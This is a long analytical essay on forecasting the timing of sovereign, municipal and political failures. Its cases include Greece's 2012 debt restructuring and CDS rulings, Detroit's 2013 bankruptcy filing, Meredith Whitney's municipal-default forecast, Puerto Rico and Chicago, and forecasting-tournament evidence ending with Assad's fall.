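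On February 23 the Greek parliament passed an act that let a two-thirds majority of voting bondholders, by value, bind all holders of bonds under Greek law, which made up about 86% of the total. The rating agency Standard & Poor's declared Greece in selective default four days later. A committee of ten dealers and five investors, run by a trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), decided whether credit default swaps on Greek debt would pay. On March 1 it ruled unanimously that no default had yet occurred (ISDA, 2012). ISDA's *Greek Sovereign CDS Credit Event Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2012) explains that the committee may consider only what has already happened, so it could not rule in advance on Greece's plan to bind the minority. On March 9 Greece carried out that plan, and the committee ruled unanimously that the swaps should pay. A forecast of a default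 by the end of February was therefore right by the rating agency's definition but wrong by that of the swap contracts.

The payout on the swaps also depended on an auction on March 19 to value Greek bonds, but by then Greece had exchanged most of the old ones. The committee used the new bonds instead, and the cheapest traded at 21.5% of face value. By luck or design, this was close to the value of the whole package that bondholders had received for each 100 of old debt. If the package had been very safe bonds with a face value of 25, trading at 90% of that, bondholders would have received 22.5 and lost about as much as they did, but the swaps would have paid only 10 for each 100 insured.

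For each €100 of old debt, private bondholders received €15 in short-term notes from the European rescue fund and new Greek bonds with a face value of €31.50. They also received a security, worth about €0.20, that would pay a little extra if Greece's economy grew fast enough.

| Creditor | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private holders who accepted or whom the majority outvoted | €199 billion | About 23 per 100 of face value |
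| Private holders who held out, nearly all with foreign-law bonds | €6.4 billion | Repaid in full |
| ECB and national central banks | About €57 billion | Exempt, repaid in full |
| Buyers of default swaps | €2.5 billion paid out | 78.5 per 100 insured |

Zettelmeyer and colleagues estimate the average loss at 59–65%, compared with keeping the old bonds at the same risk as the new ones. Greece offered all private holders the same package, so the loss was at least 75% on bonds due within a year but less than 50% on those due after 2025. Some funds had bought bonds close to maturity at a large discount, betting that Greece would pay for a little longer. For these investors, knowing which law governed a bond was more useful than predicting the date of default. Those holding the Greek-law bond due on March 20 lost more than three quarters of its face value. The holders of an English-law bond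 due on May 15 had rejected the exchange, and Greece repaid them in full.

The payout on the swaps caused no bank failures or panic. It was small because investors had cut their net holdings of Greek swaps from more than €7 billion at the end of 2009 to less than €2.5 billion.

### A 90% chance of leaving the euro

Many economists expected Greece to leave the euro next, an exit that Buiter's team at Citigroup had named "Grexit." In the February 2012 report that accurately forecast the default, the team also raised its estimated chance of an exit within 18 months from 25–30% to 50%. In June, after two elections, Greece had a government that supported the rescue program. Buiter (2012) wrote in *Race to Save the Euro Would Follow 'GREXIT'* that this "greatly lessens the risk of early Grexit."

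Five weeks later, on July 26, his team put the chance of an exit within 12 to 18 months at 90%, because Greece had again missed its targets and its lenders were losing patience. *Don't forget the eurozone* (Hern, 2012) reported that they thought an exit most likely within two or three quarters. They also expected both Spain and Italy to need some form of full bailout by the end of the year, according to Treasury & Risk's *Citi Sees 90% Chance of Greek Exit* (2012). On the same day, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. Citigroup's economists lowered their estimate in October, according to Business Insider. Greece was still in the euro when the 18 months ended in January 2014. Italy had needed no bailout, and Spain had borrowed only to support its banks.

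A 90% forecast should fail one time in ten, so one failure does not prove that it was unreasonable. The speed of the changes is more worrying. Greece's debts were much the same in July as in June, but Buiter had changed his view of how long other governments would go on paying. He had little evidence on that beyond their public statements, which they also used to put pressure on Greece. Nor did those governments act as his argument about contagion implied. Draghi's promise protected Spain and Italy, which should have made it easier to let Greece leave the euro, but that November the lenders gave Greece lower interest rates and more time to repay. In another article for Citigroup, Buiter had given exit a probability of only 20 or 25% and warned that its timing was "bound to come as an unexpected and deeply disruptive event."

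### Default as a debt threshold

In September 2012 two researchers at the New England Complex Systems Institute published a model that did give dates. Lagi and Bar-Yam (2012), in *The European debt crisis*, began by working out the chance of default, P, from interest rates. A lender should be indifferent between a safe German bond that pays r and a risky Greek one that pays i and returns a share ρ of the money after a default. This gives

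P = (1 − (1 + r)/(1 + i)) / (1 − ρ).

If Greece pays 22%, Germany pays 1.5% and lenders would recover half, P is 34%.

They then compared P with Greece's debt as a multiple of national income, R, for each year from 2001 to 2011, and found that it closely followed the curve

P = [1 − 1/(1 + e^((R − R_c)/η))] / (1 − ρ),

with a threshold R_c of 2.0 and a spread η of 0.18. With a recovery of one half, the chance is about 2% when debt is 120% of income, 32% at 170% and 100% at 200%. They projected the growth of the debt and found that, without intervention, it would reach 200% in March 2013. The same method gave dates for four other countries, each with its own threshold.

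| Country | Projected default without intervention | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | March 2013 | Restructured in March 2012 |
| Portugal | March 2013 | No default; rescue loans from 2011 to 2014 |
| Ireland | April 2014 | No default; rescue loans from 2010 to 2013 |
| Spain | May 2014 | No default; European loan for its banks |
| Italy | July 2016 | No default and no rescue loans |

The paper appeared six months after Greece's 2012 default, so its Greek date was not a forecast of that default. The model's probability of default was 33% when Greece defaulted. Lagi and Bar-Yam blamed herd behavior by bond traders for the default coming earlier than the model's date, since Greek bonds fell from 57% to 21% of face value between July and December 2011. A simpler explanation is that European leaders had announced in October 2011 that they wanted bondholders to lose half their money, and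 a large bond fell due in March 2012.

The dates were also far less precise than they looked. If lenders expected to recover 80% instead of half, default would become certain at a debt of 175% of income, and if they expected to recover 20%, at 225%. A debt growing by 25 percentage points a year would take two years to cross that range. Above the threshold, the formula gives impossible probabilities, such as 150% for a debt of 220% and a recovery of one half. The fits for Spain and Ireland used only five years of data.

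The projections assumed no intervention, so the fact that Portugal and Ireland avoided default does not refute them. Italy is a better test because it took no rescue loans, although the ECB bought many of its bonds. In the model, default becomes certain at an interest rate of roughly 100%, but Italy was paying about 1.2% on ten-year bonds in July 2016. Greece's debt passed 200% of national income in 2020, when its ten-year yield was around 1%. By then official lenders held most of the debt, and the ECB was buying Greek bonds. The curve had described how private investors set interest rates during one decade, and it stopped working when those investors no longer decided whether Greece could borrow.

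### The missed payment of June 2015

Greece's borrowing costs fell after the Citigroup forecast. In December 2012 Greece borrowed €11.3 billion from the European rescue fund to buy back €31.9 billion of its new bonds at about a third of face value. Private investors had held €206 billion of Greek bonds in February 2012, and after the buyback they held €35 billion. In April 2014 the government sold a five-year bond at an interest rate of just under 5%.

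In January 2015 Greek voters elected Syriza, a left-wing party that promised to end the spending cuts, and the risk that Greece would leave the euro returned. In February Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, said it was "just a matter of time" before Greece left. A month later George Soros said that Greece was "going down the drain." Marcel Fratzscher, a German economist who had worked at the ECB, called an exit the worst option for Greece but said it was becoming more likely. Greenspan gave no deadline, so his forecast can never be proved wrong, and it didn't help anyone who had to decide what to do that year.

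By mid-April the ten-year yield was 11.8%, and default swaps implied a 77% chance of default within five years, according to Markit data published by S&P Global. By June 18 the implied chance was 82%. But S&P Global noted that only two or three dealers still quoted prices and that the outstanding swaps covered $588 million. With so little trading, swap prices were much weaker evidence than they had been in 2010 and 2011.

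On June 30, 2015, Greece became the first advanced economy to miss a payment to the IMF, failing to pay about €1.5 billion. The government had already closed the banks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On July 5 Greek voters rejected the lenders' terms by 61% to 39%, and Buiter again made exit his main forecast. On July 13 the government accepted similar terms. It made the missed IMF payment on July 20, and in August it received a third loan program of up to €86 billion.

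A forecast that Greece would default by the end of June 2015 was correct if default meant missing any payment, but wrong if it meant missing a bond payment, because the government kept paying private bondholders and the swaps did not pay out. Forecasts that Greece would leave the euro were closer to being right than they appear. Germany's finance minister had formally proposed that Greece leave for at least five years, and the final negotiations lasted all night.

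In June 2018 the European lenders postponed payments on a large part of their loans by ten years. The last program ended on August 20, 2018, when the ten-year yield was a little over 4%.

### Would a certain crisis already have happened?

The economist Scott Sumner looked back at the predictions of 2015 in *Lessons from Greece*, an April 2019 post on his blog, TheMoneyIllusion. He argued that if a crisis were fairly certain, "it likely would have already happened." Observers can see that a mountain road is dangerous without knowing which car will crash. He had also long disputed the claim that Greece's debt, at about 180% of national income, was unpayable. He thought repayment depended on whether Greeks were willing to pay.

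His first argument resembles the one about currency pegs, that nobody waits to take a certain profit. It fits Greece's private lenders fairly well, since they refused to renew their loans in April 2010, almost two years before the default. It doesn't apply to the governments that replaced them, which were not lending for profit and could postpone a default that everyone expected. The market treated a default as nearly certain in September 2011, but Greece didn't default until six months later. Greece's survival in 2015 was evidence that its lenders would go on paying, but much weaker evidence about its finances.

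The second argument depends on the terms of the loans. A debt of 180% of national income costs 9% of that income every year at an interest rate of 5%, but only 2.7% at a rate of 1.5%. Greece could afford its debt after 2012 largely because European governments charged it very little interest and gave it decades to repay. The later rescues can therefore count as another form of default if the lenders accepted less than a fair return.

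How much the governments gave up depends on what interest rate would have been fair. Zettelmeyer and colleagues valued the €11.3 billion loan for the 2012 buyback at €10.8 billion at a rate of 3.5%, close to what it cost Greece to borrow from official lenders. At the 11.75% that private investors demanded after the buyback, the loan was worth only €2.7 billion. By the second valuation, the official lenders lost a larger share of their money on the day they lent it than private bondholders had lost in the exchange. But Greece missed no payments on the loan, so no default swap would have covered the loss, and someone who had predicted it could not have cited a date of failure.

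## Detroit and other American cities, 2010 to 2026

An American city that cannot pay its debts has more control over when it fails than Greece had, because its creditors can sue it and refuse to lend more but cannot force it into bankruptcy. Only the city can file, and it needs its state's permission.

### Who decides when a city goes bankrupt

Chapter 9 of the US bankruptcy code lets a local government reduce its debts under federal court supervision. Creditors can force a company into bankruptcy, but only a municipality itself can start a Chapter 9 case, according to the law firm Troutman (2020). State law must specifically authorize the filing (Justia, *Eligibility for Chapter 9*). ALEC, an association of state legislators, counts 24 states that allow filings (some with conditions), three that give limited permission and two that prohibit them. The other 21 have no law authorizing a filing,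 so their local governments cannot file.

The city must also be insolvent on the day it files. Judge Steven Rhodes, who decided whether Detroit could use Chapter 9, set out two ways to meet this condition in his *Opinion Regarding Eligibility* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2013). Either the city is already failing to pay most of its debts on time, or it will be unable to pay them in the current budget year or the next. It must also have negotiated with its creditors in good faith, unless there are too many of them or too little time.

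These rules limit how early a city can file for bankruptcy but set no deadline for filing. Boise County, Idaho, filed in 2011, and a judge dismissed the case because the county could still pay its debts. The city council of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, filed the same year, and a judge dismissed that case because state law forbade the filing. A city that qualifies can put off filing for years by cutting services, skipping pension contributions and borrowing. A forecaster with good data on a city's finances can estimate when it will first be able to file, but after that the date depends on decisions by the mayor and the governor, and neither is likely to win votes by choosing bankruptcy.

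### Fifty to a hundred defaults

Meredith Whitney, a Wall Street analyst, became famous for warning in October 2007 that bank shares would collapse (Sellers, *Meredith Whitney on her 60 Minute warnings*, 2010). On December 19, 2010, she told the CBS program *60 Minutes* to expect "50 to 100 sizeable defaults" or more on municipal bonds, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. She said the defaults would be "something to worry about within the next 12 months," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Municipal bonds thrive after predictions of disaster* (2011).

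Whitney's firm had spent two years studying the 15 largest states, but she did not expect any state to default. Her forecast was therefore about cities, counties and other local bodies, and Financial Advisor's *Whitney Municipal Bond Apocalypse Is Short on Default Specifics* found little in her research to support it.

Within days, the Bloomberg columnist Joe Mysak published a rival forecast, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2010), of between 100 and 200 defaults in 2011, worth perhaps $5 billion or $10 billion. His count was higher than Whitney's because he knew that most defaults are small. He pointed out in InvestmentNews' *Has Meredith Whitney lost the muni bond plot?* that most modern defaults on municipal bonds are not by governments. Nursing homes, housing projects and private developers also borrow in this market, through public authorities.

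Investors took Whitney seriously. The interest rate on the safest 30-year municipal bonds rose from 3.85% on November 1, 2010 to 5.09% on January 17, 2011, enough to cut the price of a bond issued at the earlier rate from 100 to about 81. Part of that fall came before her interview, so she can't have caused all of it. The panic did not push cities into default, because a typical city repays its bonds over 20 or 30 years at a fixed rate, and higher rates raise only the cost of new borrowing. By May 2011 defaults were running at or below their normal level, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). Municipal bonds returned more than 10% that year, so investors who sold in January took a loss and then missed the recovery.

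One very large failure did occur within her 12 months, when Jefferson County, Alabama, filed for bankruptcy in November 2011 with debts of more than $4 billion, then a record. The table compares her forecast with the totals counted by rating agencies and data firms.

| | Number of defaults | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Whitney's forecast | 50 to 100 "sizeable" ones, or more | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
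| Issuers rated by S&P, yearly average, 2004 to 2014 | 6.7 of any size | |
| Issuers rated by Moody's, 1970 to 2021 in total | 114 | Just over $72 billion |
| All first-time missed payments, 2024 | 60 | $2.1 billion |
| All first-time missed payments, 2025 to December 15 | 51 | $1.5 billion |

The Moody's totals come from Bond Case Briefs' *Muni Defaults* (2022). The investment firm Western Asset published Bloomberg's figures for 2024 and 2025. Even $200 billion would be almost three times the combined value of all the defaults Moody's counted in 52 years. Puerto Rico, which had not yet defaulted when Whitney spoke, accounts for most of the Moody's total.

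In July 2011 Whitney said that she had never given "a precise estimate over a specific period of time." Mysak (2011), in *Meredith Whitney's muni denial doesn't jibe with what ran on 60 Minutes*, printed her original words beside the denial. She had a small point about the timing, since she had said only that people would start to worry within a year. But McDonald (2012), who defended her in Fortune magazine in *Meredith Whitney was right*, also described the forecast as quite specific. Her forecast was wrong even with a looser deadline, because nothing close to the number or value of local government defaults she predicted has occurred in the 16 years since. When Detroit filed in 2013, Whitney wrote in the Financial Times that the aftershocks would be "staggering," but dozens of other defaults did not follow.

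### How rarely municipal borrowers default

S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) reports that eight of the municipal borrowers the agency rates defaulted in 2024, or 0.03%. The research firm Municipal Market Analytics put the year's rate at 0.11%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Charter Schools and Colleges Post Record Year for Muni Distress* (2025). The firm's count includes unrated borrowers, which default more often. A forecaster asked how many municipal borrowers defaulted in 2024 could therefore defend either 8 or 60, depending on whether unrated borrowers are included.

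An average of 0.08% of municipal borrowers rated by Moody's defaulted over five years, according to the company's *US municipal bond defaults and recoveries, 1970-2022*. An earlier edition, summarized in Bond Case Briefs' *Muni Bonds Report Reinforces Stability* (2018), put the five-year rate at 0.09% for municipal borrowers and 6.7% for companies worldwide. If the 0.08% rate applied to all of the roughly 50,000 American municipal issuers, about eight would default each year.

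These rates are a good starting point for forecasting defaults across the country, and they would have shown immediately that Whitney's numbers were implausible. They are much less useful for a particular city, because a few borrowers are far more likely than the rest to default in any given year. In April 2013 Dan Gallagher, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, raised the possibility of a municipal "Armageddon." In May Moody's reported that defaults had risen since the financial crisis but were still rare, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Moody's Municipal Defaults Up Since Crisis But Still Low* (2013). Moody's was right about cities in general, but Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July.

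### Detroit runs short of cash

Detroit had about 1.85 million residents in the early 1950s and 685,000 at the end of 2012. Its income tax revenue fell by 30% in the ten years to 2012, and its funding from the state fell by 48%. In 2012 it spent almost 39% of its revenue on past obligations, such as pensions and retirees' health care.

In 2005 and 2006 Detroit borrowed $1.4 billion to put into its pension funds. Part of this debt had a floating interest rate, so the city signed contracts called swaps with two banks, which would protect it if rates rose and cost it money if they fell. Rates fell sharply in 2008, and the city later estimated that it would lose about $45 million a year for the next ten years.

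The swaps also let the banks cancel and demand a large payment (about $296 million by June 2013) if certain events occurred. Two of those events did occur when rating agencies downgraded the pension debt in March 2012 and when the state appointed an emergency manager a year later. Both times the banks preferred to negotiate and did not use their right, so someone who had read the contracts and predicted a crisis on those dates would have been wrong twice.

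State officials reviewed the city's finances repeatedly from December 2011. The table compares what officials expected at each stage with what happened next.

| Date | Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Cash would run short in April 2012 | The city borrowed $80 million in March |
| March 2012 | "Severe financial stress," which could have led to an emergency manager | The city and the state signed a reform agreement instead |
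| December 2012 | Cash might run out before June 30, 2013 | The city put off about $120 million of payments |
| June 10, 2013 | A "50/50" chance of avoiding bankruptcy | The city filed 38 days later |

The first of these forecasts resembles dividing a central bank's reserves by its yearly losses. Detroit had $96 million at the end of October 2011, and the state treasurer expected it to be gone by April, which implies a loss of about $18 million a month. At that rate, the $80 million loan would last between four and five months. The treasurer's estimate of the losses may have been quite good, but the city could still delay running out by finding more cash.

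Detroit's accounts were unreliable. For years the city had knowingly overestimated its revenue and underestimated its spending, and its cash projections changed from month to month. The pension funds' actuaries estimated their combined shortfall at just under $1 billion, while the city estimated it at $3.5 billion. This helps explain why outsiders could see that Detroit was in deep trouble long before they could say how many months it had left.

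Bond prices are an imprecise record of what investors expected because private insurers had guaranteed much of Detroit's debt, so the price of an insured bond depended on the insurer's finances as well as the city's. When the city missed a payment on its pension debt, the insurer Syncora apparently paid instead. Credit ratings show the decline more clearly. Both main agencies had rated the city's bonds as junk since early 2009, four and a half years before the bankruptcy. By June 17, 2013, S&P rated the bonds CC and Moody's rated them Caa3, both near the bottom of the scale, but the city had announced three days earlier that it would stop paying some of its debts.

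### The afternoon of July 18, 2013

Much of the timing depended on politics. Michigan law allowed the state to put an emergency manager in charge of a failing city, but the April 2012 agreement ruled this out for Detroit. Voters rejected the law in November 2012. In December the legislature passed a replacement with spending provisions attached, so voters could not overturn it. On March 15, 2013, a state board appointed Kevyn Orr, a bankruptcy lawyer, as Detroit's emergency manager.

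Orr's appointment was probably the most useful public clue to when Detroit would file, since he specialized in bankruptcy and needed only the governor's approval to file. Judge Rhodes later concluded that the filing had been a "foregone conclusion" throughout 2013 and that the city should probably have filed much earlier, perhaps even years earlier. People who had predicted Detroit's bankruptcy in 2011 or 2012 were right about the city and the reasons, but they were early because officials found ways to delay the filing.

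Orr did not admit this in public. At a community meeting on June 10, he said there was an even chance of avoiding bankruptcy, but Rhodes found that Orr knew there was no chance. Orr had the best information and also had reasons to hide it, because the city was about to open talks with its creditors and would later have to justify those talks in court. A forecaster who gave Orr's estimate extra weight because of his position would have done worse than one who ignored it.

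On June 14 Orr met about 150 creditors' representatives. He announced that the city would not make payments of $39.7 million due that day, and he offered $2 billion of new notes for $11.9 billion of unsecured debt, about 17 cents on the dollar. His proposal allowed 34 days for negotiations, until July 18, so from mid-June a careful reader could have forecast the filing to within a few weeks. As in Greece, a precise forecast became possible only once there was a published timetable, and it was useful only briefly.

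Creditors then tried to get ahead of one another. Syncora told the bank that handled Detroit's casino taxes to withhold the money, and the bank kept about $15 million, a large part of the city's monthly revenue, until a judge ordered its release. This was the closest Detroit's creditors could come to a run. The state constitution protected public pensions, and on July 3 two groups of pension holders asked a state court to stop the governor from authorizing any bankruptcy that might reduce them. The pension funds filed a similar suit on July 17.

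On July 16, Orr asked the governor for permission to file, and he received it on July 18. The city filed at 4:06 that afternoon. The state court's hearing began at 4:15, and by 4:25 the judge had signed an order forbidding the governor and Orr to take the case further. The next day she ruled that the governor must have the petition withdrawn. Rhodes held that her ruling was void because the filing had given the federal court sole authority over the question.

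If the hearing had come first, the filing might have waited for an appeal. Opponents of the bankruptcy said that the city had planned to file a day later but moved the date forward to get ahead of the hearing. Rhodes recorded their claim without confirming it. Detroit failed in the summer of 2013 because it lacked cash, but it most likely filed on that particular afternoon because of the hearing, so an analysis of the city's finances could not have predicted the exact time.

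Detroit had stopped paying its suppliers in May and missed the payment on its pension debt in June, so, as in Greece, whether a forecast of failure by June 30 was right depended on how failure was defined. Creditors' losses were no easier to predict than the date. Detroit left bankruptcy in December 2014, and its plan paid about 74 cents on the dollar to holders of bonds backed by a special property tax and less than 20 cents on the certificates from 2005 and 2006.

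### Puerto Rico waits for Congress

Unlike Detroit, Puerto Rico could not file for bankruptcy. *Chapter 9 Municipality Bankruptcy* explains that US territories and their local governments cannot use Chapter 9, so the island had no legal way to reduce its debts without its creditors' consent. Barron's magazine warned investors about Puerto Rico's borrowing in August 2013. Investors still lent it another $3.5 billion in March 2014, at almost 9% interest, partly because its constitution required it to pay holders of these bonds before anyone else.

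In June 2014 Puerto Rico passed its own bankruptcy law for its publicly owned companies. Creditors challenged it, and the US Supreme Court struck it down two years later. By then the governor, Alejandro García Padilla, had said that the island could not pay its debts of about $72 billion. After his statement, a default was hardly in doubt, but the island's many public bodies had separate debts and could default on different days. A small financing agency paid only $628,000 of the $58 million it owed in August 2015. The government's development bank missed most of a $422 million payment in May 2016.

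Puerto Rico's central government and its agencies had almost $2 billion in debt payments due on July 1, 2016. Congress had to decide before then whether to let creditors sue the island for whatever they could get. On June 30, President Obama signed a law known as PROMESA, which blocked the lawsuits immediately and created a board that could take Puerto Rico through a process much like Chapter 9. The next day, the central government defaulted on its constitutionally protected bonds for the first time.

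People who warned in 2013 that Puerto Rico would default were two or three years early. They could have used its payment schedule to identify the dates when it might default, but the form of the default also depended on a vote in Congress. The federal oversight board began the bankruptcy case in May 2017, and the central government left bankruptcy in March 2022. Puerto Rico's power company entered the process in July 2017 and was still in it eight years later.

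### Chicago and Illinois

Commentators have been predicting a default by Illinois or Chicago for at least as long as they predicted one by Detroit. Illinois and Chicago have both promised far larger pensions than they have saved for. Either could miss a payment, but neither can simply file for bankruptcy. States cannot use Chapter 9 (California State Treasurer, *D.1.1 Eligibility*), and Illinois has never given its cities general permission to use it. Governor Bruce Rauner asked for a law granting that permission in 2015, but the legislature did not pass one. Anyone forecasting that Chicago will file for bankruptcy is therefore also forecasting that Illinois will change its law.

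Illinois came closest to trouble in 2017. After two years without a full budget, it owed its suppliers and others about $15 billion, and S&P rated its bonds one step above junk. It kept paying its bondholders because state law requires it to set money aside for them every month. In July the legislature raised income taxes over the governor's veto. By the end of 2025 Moody's had raised Illinois's rating from A3 to A2, according to Breckinridge's *2026 Municipal Outlook*. S&P also puts the state in its "A" category, but it rates only three other states that low and none lower.

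Someone who was 70% sure in December 2010 that Illinois was doomed, and who thought a doomed Illinois would have a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, should by now be only about 9% sure. That figure is slightly too low, because federal money helped the state survive. In 2020 many people expected the pandemic to bankrupt cities across the country. *Municipal Bankruptcy* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, attributes the small number of filings largely to federal money and warns that the same problems may return as the money runs out. As with Greece, the forecasters were wrong partly because they didn't expect someone else to pay. Even so, the forecasts that gave a date were wrong, and the others can't be tested. Illinois's credit rating has risen since 2017, so the state is weak support for the view that the forecasts were merely early.

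Chicago is in a weaker position. On November 18, 2026, S&P warned that it might lower the city's rating, according to Pope's *Chicago faces possible credit downgrade amid budget turmoil* (2026). The city's chief financial officer had resigned abruptly, and the mayor and the council could not agree on a 2027 budget. S&P put the chance of a downgrade within 90 days at at least one in two, according to Focal News' *S&P Puts Chicago on CreditWatch, Warning of Possible Downgrade Within 90 Days* (2026). At the time, S&P rated the city BBB, two steps above junk. On December 7, Fitch cut its rating by two steps to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, according to Morningstar's *Fitch Downgrades Chicago to BBB-* (2026). In October, Moody's had kept its rating at Baa3, which is equivalent to BBB-.

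S&P's warning is a forecast with a deadline, mid-February 2027, but it concerns a downgrade, which is still far from a default. Between 2015 and 2024, only 0.04% of municipal borrowers with investment-grade ratings from Moody's defaulted within five years, according to Cumberland Advisors' *Q1 2026 Municipal Credit* (2026). Even a junk rating does not always lead to default. Moody's rated Chicago as junk from May 2015 to November 2022, and the city did not miss a bond payment. That period was three years longer than Detroit was rated junk before its bankruptcy.

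## Forecasters and prediction markets asked for dates, 2011 to 2026

Meredith Whitney and Willem Buiter each became known for one failed forecast, which is weak evidence of how well people in general can predict timing. Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence because thousands of people answer hundreds of questions with fixed deadlines. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, paid five university teams to compete in such tournaments. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project studied more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. The project called the top 2% of its forecasters each year superforecasters.

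### Forty percent in three months, 41% in six

In an experiment by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, one of the project's leaders, some forecasters estimated the chance that Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's government would fall within three months, and others estimated the chance that it would fall within six. No forecaster saw both questions.

| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months | Six-month figure if the hazard rate were constant |
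|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The last column is calculated from the three-month answers. For the superforecasters, the chance of surviving six months would be 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of not surviving.

The superforecasters' 24% implies that a government still standing after three months has an 11% chance of falling in the next three. That is slightly lower than their estimate for the first three months, which is reasonable if survival is a sign of strength. The ordinary forecasters' answers imply that the chance drops from 40% in the first three months to less than 2% in the next three, which hardly any of them can have believed.

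Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, had predicted that most people asked by when the government would fall would ignore the deadline and answer an easier question about how weak the government was. They would weigh the defections from Syria's army against Assad's loyal troops and foreign allies, and turn the result into a percentage. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues add in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that people treat such a weakness as a lasting trait, and then anchor their estimate for every later period on their percentage for the first.

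People who judge an institution's weakness correctly may therefore overestimate the probability that it will collapse by a near deadline and underestimate the probability for a distant one. The error can be very large over long periods. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Someone who adds up the yearly risks gets 100%, and someone who in effect averages them gets 1%.

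The Assad result is an extreme case. On the other questions that Mellers and her colleagues studied, ordinary forecasters gave higher estimates for longer periods, but the increases were too small.

### The fall of Assad

Assad was still in power nine years after the tournaments ended. A government with a 15% chance of falling every three months has less than a 1 in 300 chance of lasting nine years. The risk almost certainly fell a long way after the experiment, and Russia and Iran sent forces to keep him in power. On the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, 2,504 people answering *Will Bashar al-Assad cease to be president of Syria* (2019) gave a final estimate of 3% that he would leave office that year.

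On November 27, 2024, rebels began an offensive that took Aleppo, Homs and Damascus in less than two weeks. They overthrew Assad on December 8, and he fled to Moscow, according to International IDEA's *Syrian Arab Republic* (2024).

Traders on the prediction market Polymarket could bet on whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through the end of 2024. The contract's trading volume was about $10 million, according to the data site Struct. Wolinsky's *Betting on Assad's Fall* recorded its prices as the rebels advanced. The forecasting site Metaculus asked the same question on December 5 in *Will Bashar al-Assad be President of Syria on December 31, 2024?* (2024). Good Judgment Open set later deadlines for *When will Bashar Al-Assad flee Syria or cease to be its president?* (2024), a question from the user rjfmgy.

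| When | Who | Chance that Assad would fall | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Aleppo fell | Polymarket traders | 3.5% | End of 2024 |
| November 29 | Polymarket traders | 4.8% | End of 2024 |
| November 30 | Polymarket traders | 34% | End of 2024 |
| December 5–6 | 29 Metaculus forecasters | 30% | End of 2024 |
| December 7, as Damascus was falling | Polymarket traders | About 70% | End of 2024 |
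| December 7 | 64 Good Judgment Open forecasters | 80% | April 1, 2025 |

The 3.5% is higher than it looks because it covered only about five weeks. It implies a hazard rate of nearly 0.4 a year, or roughly a one in three chance of Assad falling within twelve months. But the price hardly moved when the rebels took one of Syria's largest cities. Wolinsky publicly recommended betting against Assad that day, and the bet returned about 20 times the stake. This was a good forecast, although people who made similar bets on offensives that stalled have less reason to write about them.

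Experts disagreed about whether Assad's government would fall until shortly before it did. Improve the News' *Will the Assad regime collapse* collected their statements. On December 1, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Syria's army would defeat the rebels again. The BBC's Jeremy Bowen thought it was too soon to write Assad off. On December 7, the day before Assad fell, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, wrote that the government faced "imminent collapse."

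The Good Judgment Open forecasters also gave Assad a 5% chance of falling in the four months after April 1, 2025, a 3% chance of falling in the next four, and a 12% chance of lasting beyond that. So if he survived until April, they thought he had only a 25% chance of falling in the following four months, compared with 80% in the first four. A sharp drop made sense because the offensive was likely either to reach Damascus soon or to fail.

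### How far ahead skill reaches

Philip Tetlock, another leader of the Good Judgment Project, said in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. The IARPA tournaments did not ask about events much further ahead than that. In his earlier tournaments, which asked about events up to five years away, he had found it very hard to do much better than chance. The forecasters who did were no better than a simple extrapolation of past trends.

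Tetlock and colleagues tested two views of long-range political forecasting, using forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Some skeptics think such forecasting is hopeless, because small, unforeseeable events add up until nothing in the present is a useful guide. "Meliorists" expect accuracy to last longer on some subjects than on others. Specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where the specialists had no short-term advantage.

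This gives the meliorists some support, but it comes from an easy case, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that change slowly and have known causes. The samples were small and the experts had little time to think. The results also depended on how history turned out. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been larger, and if there had been a nuclear war, it would have disappeared. The study is at best evidence that experts can pick out the likelier countries within a window of decades. It does not show that they can say when one of them will act.

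Forecasters also consistently overestimate the chance of events that can happen at any time before a deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, compared 798 Metaculus questions about such events with 775 about events on a fixed date, such as elections. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the deadline events 17.1%. The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann adjusted for subject and compared each of 202 forecasters' answers to one kind of question with their own answers to the other.

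They attribute the difference to impatience. Someone who predicts that a government will fall gets credit as soon as it does, whereas someone who predicts that it will survive has to wait for the deadline. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has a probability p of happening by the deadline and q of happening early, and values early credit 1 + r times as much as credit at the deadline. Under a standard scoring rule, the forecaster's best answer is then

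(p + qr) / (1 + qr),

which is higher than p.

Impatience is probably not the whole explanation. Forecasters who believed the chance was 17.1% would forecast 25% only if they valued early credit at least 60% more than credit at the deadline, and the typical forecast in the study was only about four months ahead. Forecasters could also make the same error by judging how weak an institution is instead of when it will fall. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts are too low when a question asks whether something will *not* happen, and they doubt that a mental bias would reverse in this way. But people who overestimate the chance that a government will fall, for whatever reason, should also underestimate the chance that it will survive.

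As a remedy, they prefer asking whether the event will have happened by a particular date and giving no credit until then. A forecaster can also correct for the error without knowing its cause by lowering the probability. In the study, events that happened 30% of the time had received forecasts of about 36%.

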